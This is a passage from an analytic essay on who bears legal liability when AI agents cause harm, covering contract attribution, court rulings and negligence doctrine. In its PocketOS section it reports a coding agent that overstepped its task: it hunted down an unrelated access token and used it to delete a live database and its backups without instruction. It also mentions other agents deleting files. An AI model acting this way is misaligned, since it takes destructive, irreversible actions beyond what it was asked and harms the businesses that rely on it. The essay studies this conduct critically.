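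In their official commentary, the drafters call an electronic agent a tool of the person who uses it. That person is generally responsible for the results, because a tool has no will of its own. The drafters thought programs might one day learn from experience and write new instructions for themselves, and they left courts to apply the definition to such programs. A 2000 federal statute likewise prevents courts from rejecting a contract merely because electronic agents formed it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the party it would bind.

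The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a similar rule in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can choose to enact. The parties to a contract may agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they have not, the model law attributes an action to the person who uses the system to perform it. The other party cannot rely on an action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

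These rules seem fair between firms that both chose to trade through software. A deployer that keeps the good bargains its agent makes should also accept most of the bad ones. But the rules apply only between the contracting parties, so they don't help a shopper who falls ill.

Bad bargains can also result from a mistake. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a mistake that nobody on either side knew about at the time. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. After changing some passwords, it failed to update a program that brought in prices from other exchanges, which left very few orders on its market. Quoine's software then began closing the positions of customers who had traded with borrowed money. B2C2's trading software used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether when there were too few orders to quote a normal price. The programs made a series of trades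 at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed them the next day, and B2C2 sued.

A party can sometimes escape a contract that it made by mistake if the other side knew of the mistake. The law does not treat software as knowing anything, so the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew and intended when he wrote the program, and anything he learned before the trades. They reasoned that the program would always give the same output for the same input, so it did only what he had set it to do. He had chosen the fallback price as a precaution, with no particular mistake by another trader in mind. The trades therefore stood, and Quoine was liable for reversing them. Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented because he thought any reasonable trader who had seen the prices would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong.

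The majority's test fits AI agents poorly, because a language model can respond differently to the same request and no programmer at the agent vendor decided what to do about soft cheese. Mance's approach and UNCITRAL's similar rule work better. Without such a rule, a firm could profit from another firm's obvious error just because none of its employees was watching.

### Statements by chatbots and search engines

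In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. A page on the same website said the discount was not available after travel, and the airline refused to pay. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) recounts Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions".

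In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for information its chatbot gave a customer, Jake Moffatt. The tribunal regarded the chatbot as part of the airline's website and held the airline responsible for everything on the site. It then found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

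Attribution was therefore not enough, and Moffatt also had to establish that the airline was careless. The decision does not bind other courts, and the facts were simple because Air Canada was telling its own customer about its own fares.

A Munich court had a harder case, in which the software drew on other people's web pages and harmed firms that had not queried it. Some of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results, falsely linked two Munich publishers to scams. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that the court found the system had confused the publishers with other companies.

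On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court I ruled that Google is directly liable for its AI Overviews because they are its own content (LG München I, 2026). Google therefore cannot use the protections that EU law gives to search engines and to firms that host other people's material. The court also rejected Google's argument that users could check the answers themselves, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

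PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* summarises the court's reasons. The overviews use their own wording, and they contained claims that appeared in none of the sources. The court also relied on the need to avoid a liability gap. If the law treated the overviews like ordinary search results, people harmed by such claims would have no remedy, because the publishers could hardly sue the source websites for claims those sites never published.

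The judgment is a preliminary injunction that bars Google from repeating the false claims. Google risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, according to LG München I. The publishers now know which firm is responsible, but the order does not compensate them for harm already done. In mid-June Google was preparing to appeal.

Schneier argues more broadly that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. Otherwise, he says, firms would have a reason to replace their writers, lawyers and doctors with software to avoid liability for the same mistakes. This is a good reason to hold deployers responsible for what their chatbots tell people, but it is less obvious how to apply it when software acts carelessly and no one relied on a promise or statement.

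### Whether an employer answers for software

Vicarious liability makes one party liable for another's wrong, as the café's owner was probably liable for the cook's. The owner could not escape liability by proving that it had hired and trained the cook well.

Mackey argues in *Who's Responsible for Agentic AI?* that vicarious liability fails with autonomous software. An employer is vicariously liable only if an employee has committed a wrong. When an AI agent causes harm, there may be no employee acting, and so no wrong to attribute to the employer.

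The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute, supports part of this objection. Under its commentary, a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent. It is an instrument of the person who uses it, even when it malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated.

One reply to Mackey is to accept this view and argue that no employee is necessary, because a person who acts through an instrument is the one acting. This reasoning works well for contracts and statements. A wholesaler that orders a room through software has ordered it, just as if it had sent a letter.

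Treating an AI agent as a tool gives accident victims less than it seems to. If a delivery driver carelessly runs someone over, his employer pays even if it did nothing wrong. But if the brakes of a well-maintained van fail without warning, the firm usually pays only if it was careless. Treating an AI agent like the van would let a firm replace an employee with software and owe less for the same mistake. The victim might still have a claim against the manufacturer, but that depends on product liability law.

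The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would close this loophole by extending employer liability. In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), he proposes that a company should count as an algorithm's employer if it substantially controls the algorithm and substantially benefits from it. The company would then answer for harm the algorithm caused as if a human employee had caused it. Diamantis argues for changing the existing rule because the reasons for making employers pay apply to software too, which does not refute Mackey's account of that rule.

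Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin deal with a related difficulty, which is that many legal rules depend on what someone intended. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), they argue that the law should judge AI programs by objective standards, such as reasonable care, and place the resulting duties on the people and organisations that use them. On this approach, the shopper would not have to prove that the booking agent meant or knew anything. She would compare what it did with what a reasonable person would have done. (Crimes are harder, since most of them require a guilty state of mind.)

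Noam Kolt is more cautious about the comparison with people. His *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses agency law and economics to identify problems that arise whenever someone delegates work, such as knowing less than the agent about its progress. Employers deal with these problems through pay, supervision and the threat of dismissal. Kolt doubts that these methods will work well on software that makes decisions very quickly and in ways that are hard to interpret.

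His doubt weakens one reason for vicarious liability, that it encourages employers to supervise. But a deployer can still choose how broad a task to give an agent and whether to use one. Another reason, that a firm that profits from an activity should pay for the harm the activity regularly causes, does not depend on supervision.

The analogy has a bigger problem when several firms are involved, because a human employee usually has one employer at a time. An agent's vendor decides how the agent works and can change it quickly, while the deployer sets its goals. Both firms benefit from the agent, so both might count as its employer under Diamantis's test. That would give victims a better chance of payment, but the firms would be left to argue over how much each should pay.

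In August 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit observed in a case about a shopping agent that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

### A supplier as its customers' agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software. Every application failed. He sued Workday, not the employers, claiming that its screening tools discriminated against him.

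Workday was not going to employ Mobley, but US laws against employment discrimination define an employer to include the employer's agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley's claim to proceed on that basis. She reasoned that employers had allegedly handed Workday the job of deciding whom to reject, which they traditionally did themselves. One rejection reached Mobley at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied, which suggests that no person had read his application. Lin distinguished such software from a spreadsheet that an employer uses only to sort candidates.

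The alleged agent here is Workday itself, a company and not a program, so the Restatement's objection does not apply. The theory gives applicants an additional party to sue without excusing the employers, and Workday may be much easier to identify than whoever configured the software at each employer.

Two years later, the parties are still fighting over who can sue together. In June 2026 Judge Lin let claims under California law go ahead because Workday has its headquarters there (Law360, *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*). On 10 November Workday asked her to reject class actions that could include millions of applicants and to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age discrimination claim (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). The hearing on that group is due on 9 March 2027 (Mills, *AI Hiring Bias Case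 Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, 2026). The court has not decided whether the software discriminated or whether Workday acted as the employers' agent.

In the November filings, Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" at issue. It says that two companies built the three disputed features, and that each customer chooses whether to turn them on and how to configure them. This is a fairly strong argument against treating all the applicants as one group, because different settings may have applied to their applications. It does less to show that Workday was never an agent, since agents normally follow their principals' instructions.

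An employer could argue the opposite, that it only followed Workday's rankings. If courts accepted both arguments, they might treat neither the employer nor Workday as having decided to reject an applicant. Judge Lin's approach avoids this for hiring, but it depends on the wording of discrimination statutes, so it would not make an agent vendor liable for spoiled cheese.

### Whose permission counts on another firm's site

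An agent that works on another firm's site may have permission from its user but not from the site's owner, as in *Amazon v Perplexity*. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional AI assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon refused to allow this. In *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a lawyer for Amazon accused Perplexity of covertly intruding into Amazon's websites, and Amazon sued in November 2025.

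Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon accounts. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the customers' permission made no difference to the district court because Amazon had not given its own. The judge followed an older ruling against Power Ventures. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), that ruling lets a platform shut out a third party even if the platform's users consent to the access.

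The Ninth Circuit vacated the order on 4 August 2026, concluding that the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's site. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity, which sends back instructions for navigating the page. Only the customer's browser communicates with Amazon. The court also concluded that the assistant was "a tool, not a person". MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left this ruling in place on 10 September.

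So it is unclear whether a user's permission is enough when the owner refuses. ZwillGen, a law firm, points out that the appeals court never decided whether Perplexity had acted without authorization. Perplexity won the appeal because it probably had not entered Amazon's computers itself. The district court had ruled for Amazon on permission, but its order no longer has force. The appeals court judged only whether Amazon was likely to win, so the case continues.

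The court left Amazon other ways to object, such as setting terms of service for its customers and possibly bringing claims in contract or tort. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that relied more on contract law. Amazon had also begun to block Muse, Meta's assistant, telling users that an unauthorized AI agent violated the conditions they had accepted.

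Perplexity's victory could be bad for its customers. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against them, since they are the ones who accessed the site. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* reports that Amazon at first suspended some customers' accounts, then changed its mind. The appeals court read the hacking law narrowly partly because Amazon's theory might make criminals of ordinary people who use an AI browser.

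The result also depends heavily on how Perplexity built its product. Cooley thinks a company might count as entering a site if its own servers contacted the site directly, or if it had more control over its agent. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports a software industry group's complaint that the decision "creates profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for it. The complaint is partly fair, because moving the same assistant from a customer's laptop to Perplexity's servers could change who is legally responsible, even though the customer would notice no difference.

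*Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Perplexity compared its assistant to a browser that fills in an address at checkout. Amazon replied that Perplexity itself had likened the assistant to an efficient human shopper. The court did not choose between these comparisons. If software is a tool, it isn't liable, but someone still has to decide whose tool it was. The Ninth Circuit looked at whose computer made contact, the Munich court at whose content the public saw, and Judge Lin at who had taken over the employers' work. In a chain of firms, these tests could identify different firms.

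### The cold-store booking

In a US state with the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, the cheese booking would bind the wholesaler and the warehouse company even though no employee saw the terms, because each used its agent to make contracts of this kind. The wholesaler owes six days' rent. The warehouse company owed a room at 12°C, which it supplied. The agent vendor, the model developer and the tool provider are not parties to the booking, much as a telephone company is not a party to deals its customers make by phone.

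The wholesaler could perhaps argue that its agent exceeded its authority. If the agent were a human buyer, a court would first ask what the buyer reasonably believed the wholesaler wanted. The wholesaler had told it to find suitable storage at a low price. A buyer who asked a specialist service and was told 12°C might reasonably have thought the room was suitable, and would then have had actual authority to book it.

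A buyer without actual authority can still bind an employer through apparent authority, which exists when the employer's own conduct leads the other side to reasonably believe that the buyer may make the deal. The wholesaler connected its agent to the booking system and so presented the agent as able to make bookings. A private limit on temperatures would not bind the warehouse company unless it knew of the limit or had reason to. If the agent had presented a signed delegation stating the limit, the warehouse company would have had notice, and the wholesaler could probably refuse to pay.

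Strictly speaking, a program that cannot legally be an agent has no authority to exceed. Courts could still borrow the rules on agents' authority, because they protect a party that relied reasonably on what it saw. On either approach, the wholesaler may object that its agent went too far, and the warehouse company may say the same of its booking agent. The wholesaler could not use this excuse against the cooperative, because it made promises to the cooperative itself.

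The wholesaler might instead claim that it made a mistake. This would probably fail under the majority's test in *Quoine*, because no one who built the booking agent knew the figure was wrong. The claim has a better chance under UNCITRAL's rule on unexpected actions if the instruction mentioned soft cheese and the warehouse company, as a firm that stores food, should have realised that no one would want it kept at 12°C. But cancelling the booking would save the wholesaler only the rent and would not compensate it for the $400,000 of lost cheese.

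For that loss, the cooperative's best claim is probably under its own contract with the wholesaler. If the wholesaler promised to keep the cheese properly chilled, it broke that promise and generally has to pay, even if it was not careless and even though software chose the room. The contract might, however, limit what the wholesaler owes.

The wholesaler would then try to recover the money from others. Under the reasoning in Moffatt's case, the reply of 12°C was the tool provider's own statement, even if no employee ever saw it. The wholesaler would still have to prove that the tool provider was careless and that it was reasonable to rely on the figure without checking. It would have more trouble recovering from the warehouse company, whose booking agent confirmed a room at the temperature the wholesaler had asked for and made no statement about cheese.

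The shopper has no contract with any of these firms, and none of them told her anything she relied on. If courts adopted Diamantis's proposal, she could ask whether a human buyer who booked the same room would have been careless. Someone who arranges cheese storage for a living would probably have questioned 12°C. In that case the wholesaler would owe her $30,000 even if its managers had chosen and supervised the agent carefully. If courts treat the agent as an instrument, she has to prove that the wholesaler or another firm was itself careless, unless she can use product liability.

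## Negligence, and dividing one loss among several firms

The shopper who ate the spoiled cheese has no contract with any of the firms, so her most obvious claim is in negligence, the branch of law that makes people pay for harm they carelessly cause. She would have to prove that a firm owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty by taking less care than a reasonable firm would, that the breach caused her illness, and that this kind of harm was foreseeable. The cooperative could make the same kind of claim for its spoiled cheese.

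Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, questions many scholars' view that AI is too opaque and unpredictable for these rules, and notes that human decisions are imperfect too. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led initiative, concluded that English law can already resolve most disputes about AI harm without new legislation. The taskforce's statement does not bind courts, but it may well be right about a single firm using a single system. When a chain of firms is involved, every step of a negligence claim is harder.

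### Who owes a duty

A duty of care does not require a contract. In 1932 the House of Lords allowed a woman to sue a ginger beer maker over a bottle that she said contained a snail, although a friend had bought it for her. By the same reasoning, the wholesaler and the warehouse company plausibly owe a duty to whoever eats the food they handle.

The tool provider never handled food and only supplied a number. In *Winter v G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms and eating what they had picked. A US appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. A service that sells storage temperatures to food firms seems different because its customers' software acts on each answer at once, but the shopper would have to persuade a court of this. The model developer is even more remote. According to Legal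 IT Insider, the UK taskforce thinks developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harms further down the chain.

Abungu (2026) argues in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that US law most urgently needs reform at this step. Some courts examine the detailed facts to decide whether a harm was foreseeable enough for a duty to exist, so a claim can fail before the court considers how careful the firm was. Abungu would have courts decide duty by clear categories that favour claimants, and examine the detailed facts only for breach and causation. Abungu reasons that firms whose choices make unexpected outcomes more likely should not benefit from that unpredictability. The proposal covers personal injury, so it would help the shopper but not the cooperative.

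A firm usually satisfies its own duty by choosing a competent contractor. The exceptions are non-delegable duties. *New tech, old law* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) lists these among the topics that the UK taskforce added to its final statement. If the wholesaler had such a duty to keep food safe, it would have to pay for carelessness by the warehouse company or the agent vendor. But English courts recognise few of these duties, mostly to protect vulnerable people such as patients and schoolchildren.

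### How much care each firm should take

In 1947 the US judge Learned Hand suggested a test for carelessness. Under this test, a party is careless if it leaves out a precaution whose cost, *B*, is less than *P* × *L*, where *P* is the probability of the harm the precaution would prevent and *L* is the size of that harm.

Suppose wrong temperatures cause losses averaging $100,000 a year. The tool provider, the wholesaler and the warehouse company could each add an automatic check for $10,000 a year, and each check would catch four in five of the errors that reach it.

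| Checks already in place | Yearly loss one more check would prevent | Cost of the check |
|---|---|---|
| None | $80,000 | $10,000 |
| One | $16,000 | $10,000 |
| Two | $3,200 | $10,000 |

Only two checks are worth their cost, but Hand's formula does not determine which two firms should have them. If none of the three firms has a check, each can say that it reasonably expected the other two to have one. A court would have to consider what each firm knew about the others, what it had promised and how well it understood food.

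The claimant also needs evidence of what went wrong inside each firm. When an accident rarely happens without carelessness, courts sometimes let a jury infer carelessness from the accident itself, but usually only if the defendant controlled its cause. No single firm controlled the cheese booking. California's Supreme Court relaxed this requirement in 1944 for a patient who had his appendix removed and woke with an injured shoulder. He had been unconscious and could not know who had hurt him, so the court expected the doctors and nurses to explain the injury. The cooperative is in a similar position, but courts have been reluctant to relax the requirement when the defendants are less closely connected than a surgical team.

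### Whose carelessness caused the loss

A careless act normally counts as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The tool provider's wrong figure easily meets this test. A missing check can meet it too, because civil courts generally require proof only that something is more likely than not. If the wholesaler's check would have caught four errors in five, it would probably have caught this one.

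Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, complains that scholars who write about AI liability have largely avoided causation because it is hard to decide whether AI caused an accident. When several firms are involved, one firm's carelessness can also hide another's. If two of the three firms needed for the safeguard declined to cooperate, each could say that the cheese would have spoiled anyway because the other had declined. US courts hold two people liable if they carelessly start fires that merge and burn down a house, and either fire would have been enough to destroy it. The same rule could make both firms liable for refusing the safeguard, although neither could have guaranteed the cheese's safety.

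Sometimes the claimant can't tell which careless party caused the harm. In *Summers v Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly in another man's direction and one of them hit him in the eye. Because the injured man could not prove which hunter had hit him, California's Supreme Court made both liable unless one could prove that the shot was not his. This rule would help the cooperative if the tool provider had two careless data suppliers and no record of which one sent 12°C. It would not help if only one supplier had been careless.

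A firm might also argue that a later event broke the link between its carelessness and the harm. This usually fails if the later event was foreseeable, as another firm's reliance on a temperature service surely was. The software's independence is no better a defense, and California now bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. *Acting with AI*, a 2026 paper on tort law (the law of civil wrongs, including negligence), welcomes the move away from the idea that autonomous action breaks the chain of accountability, but warns against then treating every harm as the act of one responsible party.

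### When every firm took reasonable care

Now suppose that the tool provider tested its data and the wholesaler's agent compared the figure with a second source, but both relied on a respected table of food temperatures that contained a misprint. The warehouse company had good reason to trust a specialist wholesaler. The cheese still spoiled and the shopper fell ill, but she cannot recover damages in negligence because every firm took reasonable care.

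This is the best argument that AI agents create a liability gap. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents pose to third parties.

Part of the reply is that the firms need only have foreseen the type of harm. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers had left paraffin lamps around an open manhole in Edinburgh. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords accepted that no one could have foreseen the explosion but held that burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable, which was enough. Similarly, food firms need not have predicted that one firm's agent would pass a wrong figure to another's, because they know that food spoils when they store it at the wrong temperature.

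This depends on how broadly a court describes the harm. Soon after *Hughes*, the English Court of Appeal rejected the claim of a worker burned when a vat of molten liquid erupted, a minute or two after a cover slipped into it. Burns from a splash were foreseeable, but the court treated an eruption as a different kind of danger. A defendant will therefore describe an agent's mistake in as much detail as possible. For the cheese, the broad description makes more sense, because the risk of spoilage is the reason anyone asks for a storage temperature.

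Known failures also raise the standard of care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed weather forecasts that would have let them avoid a storm, and they lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand's court found the tugs unseaworthy because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap precaution. AI firms therefore can't defend themselves just by pointing out that their competitors were equally lax.

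Coding agents now have a fairly long list of known failures. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported in September that one agent had deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes another loss. After such reports, a firm that lets an agent delete files with no way to recover them can hardly call the result unforeseeable. But the reports count only against firms that acted after they appeared, since courts judge care by what a firm knew or should have known at the time.

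These replies narrow the gap but do not close it. With two checks in the earlier example, losses still average $4,000 a year. That is one $400,000 loss a century for one wholesaler, but ten a year if a thousand wholesalers use similar agents. Negligence law leaves these losses with the victims by design, because further precautions would cost more than they saved. It did so long before AI, but victims will bear more losses if firms are not liable for their software's mistakes as they are for their employees'. Some proposals would avoid this by making developers strictly liable.

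### Financial loss without damage

The cooperative's claim is stronger because it owned the cheese, which was physically ruined. Courts are much less willing to make a careless stranger pay for purely financial loss, meaning lost money that does not result from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property.

Suppose the tool provider's carelessness causes its service to return −120°C. The wholesaler's agent finds no room that cold and books nothing. The cheese stays in the cooperative's store and misses the holiday market, and the cooperative sells it for $150,000 instead of $400,000. The cooperative has lost $250,000, but nothing it owns is damaged. It could claim from the wholesaler if the wholesaler had promised to find storage, but a negligence claim against the tool provider would probably fail.

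The distinction can divide the losses from a single accident. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), contractors carelessly cut a power cable to an English factory. The factory recovered £368 for metal ruined in its furnace and the £400 profit it would have made on that metal. It recovered nothing for the £1,767 profit on four further batches that it could not melt while the power was off. On the original facts of the cold-store example, restaurants that had ordered the cheese and lost a weekend's sales would likewise recover nothing for those sales.

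One reason for the rule is that a careless act can disrupt thousands of businesses, and no one could predict or insure the total loss. California's Supreme Court relied partly on this reason in 2019, when it rejected claims by businesses that lost customers after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. Another reason is that firms can often protect themselves by contract. Some financial losses are also another firm's gain, as when a restaurant runs out of cheese and its diners go to one that still has some.

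The argument about contracts is weaker for a long chain, because the victim may not know that the careless firm exists. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* asks who should pay when an AI system makes an error its user could not have foreseen and an uninvolved third party loses money. Under present law, often no one has to. The main exception is for a firm that takes responsibility for giving accurate information to a particular person who then relies on it. The wholesaler might use this exception against the tool provider, but the cooperative and the restaurants probably could not, because they never asked the tool provider for information.

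### The PocketOS deletion

According to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which sells reservation and payment software to car rental businesses, on 24 April 2026. The harm was mostly financial, and the case involved three other firms. Cursor supplied the agent, which ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and the cloud provider Railway held the database.

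PocketOS's founder, Crane, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He wrote that the agent was doing a routine task in a test version of the system when its login details did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, though no one had told it to delete anything. It found an access token, a kind of password for software, in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but the token also let the agent delete live data. A single request, which took nine seconds, deleted the database and the backups stored with it.

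PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, the rental businesses had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway confirms the central facts. Writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says its system received a properly authenticated request and carried it out. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo this, but deletions through its programming interface took effect immediately. Railway recovered the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, quotes Crane as saying this took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive became involved.

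The two companies disagree about some details. Crane wrote that Railway had no way to limit a token's powers. Abdelwahab writes that Railway offered narrower tokens but did not make the choice obvious, so the easiest route produced an overly powerful token. Crane believed the recent backups were gone, while Railway says they only appeared to be unavailable and that it also kept copies elsewhere. Leib's story does not include Cursor's or Anthropic's side, although ABC News had asked both for comment. Crane also published a message in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. The message is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model's later explanation may not describe what produced its behaviour.

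PocketOS, the deployer, gave the agent access to a file containing a powerful token and had no recent backup outside Railway. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, points out that the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access it had. In its favour, PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules and paid for a leading model. Crane says that nothing warned him how much the token could do, and that he would not have stored it if he had known.

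The case against Cursor is mainly that it knew its safeguards could fail. Crane quotes its documentation as describing guardrails that can stop the agent from destroying live systems. He also says that in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in a mode meant to restrict what the agent could do. Cursor could reply that its customers choose which actions need approval, and that it was not responsible for the token or the immediate deletion. The strength of this reply would depend on PocketOS's settings, which Crane does not describe in detail.

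Anthropic trained a model that searched for a token outside its task and used it to do something destructive that no one had requested. If Anthropic knew that the model tended to do this and could have prevented it at reasonable cost, that would support a claim that it was careless. But Anthropic did not build Cursor's agent, write its safety rules or decide which files it could read. Crane blamed Cursor, Railway and the design of the backups, and left the model's share of responsibility for a later article.

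Railway had the easiest precaution available. It already delayed deletions on its website, so it knew how to make them reversible, and within days it did the same for its programming interface. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) says the company made the change after seeing this incident. US courts generally do not let claimants use later repairs to prove carelessness, partly so that firms are not afraid to make them. But the website delay predated the deletion, so a court could consider it. Railway may also have had a warning. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a support request that appears to predate the PocketOS case, johanstivenrengifo complained that Railway's own AI agent had deleted a disk when asked only to analyse a connection error. In Railway's defence, automated systems had long relied on its interface to carry out authorised requests, and Railway recovered the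 data.

On these facts, the strongest claims of carelessness are probably against Railway and PocketOS. The rental businesses would still have trouble recovering from Railway, Cursor or Anthropic, because they lost time and bookings. That loss is purely financial unless a court treats the deleted data as their property, and courts disagree on whether to do so. They have a better claim against PocketOS under their contracts with it.

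Crane wrote that he had contacted a lawyer, but no lawsuit, settlement or payment appears to have become public. Railway made useful amends by restoring the data and changing its product, but as far as is known, the rental businesses have borne that weekend's costs themselves.

### Dividing $400,000 when one firm cannot pay

If a court finds several firms careless, it has to apportion the loss by deciding what each should pay. *Acting with AI* notes that tort law has long had ways to spread liability among several parties.

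Suppose a court finds that the warehouse company was not at fault and divides the $400,000 cheese loss among the other four firms. It assigns 40% to the wholesaler, 30% to the agent vendor, 20% to the tool provider and 10% to the model developer. The vendor is insolvent and can pay nothing.

Under several liability, each firm owes only its own share. The wholesaler pays $160,000, the tool provider $80,000 and the model developer $40,000. The cooperative recovers $280,000 but not the vendor's $120,000 share.

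Under joint and several liability, each firm owes the cooperative the whole loss, but the cooperative can't collect more than $400,000 in total. The solvent firms share the missing $120,000 in proportion to their percentages, so the wholesaler (40 percent) takes four sevenths of it, the tool provider (20 percent) two sevenths and the developer (10 percent) one seventh.

| Firm | Share of fault | Pays under several liability | Pays under joint and several liability |
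|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesaler | 40% | $160,000 | $228,571 |
| Agent vendor (insolvent) | 30% | $0 | $0 |
| Tool provider | 20% | $80,000 | $114,286 |
| Model developer | 10% | $40,000 | $57,143 |
| **Cooperative recovers** | | **$280,000** | **$400,000** |

The last column shows what the firms pay once they have settled accounts among themselves. The cooperative could first collect the full $400,000 from the model developer, perhaps because it is the richest. The developer would then have to recover $228,571 from the wholesaler and $114,286 from the tool provider through contribution claims. If the wholesaler were also insolvent, the tool provider would pay $266,667, and the developer, with a tenth of the fault, would pay $133,333, a third of the loss.

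That result is the main objection to joint and several liability, and it may lead cautious firms to avoid small customers and suppliers. But under several liability, the cost of the vendor's insolvency falls on the cooperative, which was not at fault and did not choose the vendor. The wholesaler chose the vendor and could have checked its finances or asked for proof of insurance. This is a good reason to prefer joint and several liability for firms that dealt with the insolvent firm, but a weaker reason to apply it to the tool provider, which may never have heard of the vendor.

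English courts generally apply joint and several liability. Some US states have abolished it for most cases, while others apply it only to defendants above a certain share of fault. California applies it to economic losses such as medical bills and ruined goods, but makes each defendant pay only its own share of the compensation for pain and suffering. The shopper could therefore collect all her medical costs there from any one liable firm, but would have to collect each firm's share of the compensation for pain and suffering separately.

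### Benavides v Tesla

A Florida jury has divided responsibility between a driver and the maker of a partly automated car, though courts have not yet published a comparable division among the firms behind an AI agent. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Insurance Journal (2026) recounts that he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped and drove through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The car hit a parked vehicle and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

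In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and the driver, McGee, responsible for the rest. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists the damages against Tesla as $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. Florida generally applies several liability, under which each defendant pays only its own share of the compensation, so Tesla's $42.6 million is a third of a total of about $129 million. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately. Under joint and several liability, Tesla might have had to pay much of McGee's share too.

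Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was pending in August according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). The Chamber, a business group that supports Tesla in the appeal, objects to a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. *The T.J. Hooper* strongly answers that objection in negligence cases, but *Benavides* is a product liability case, where the rules on industry practice can differ.

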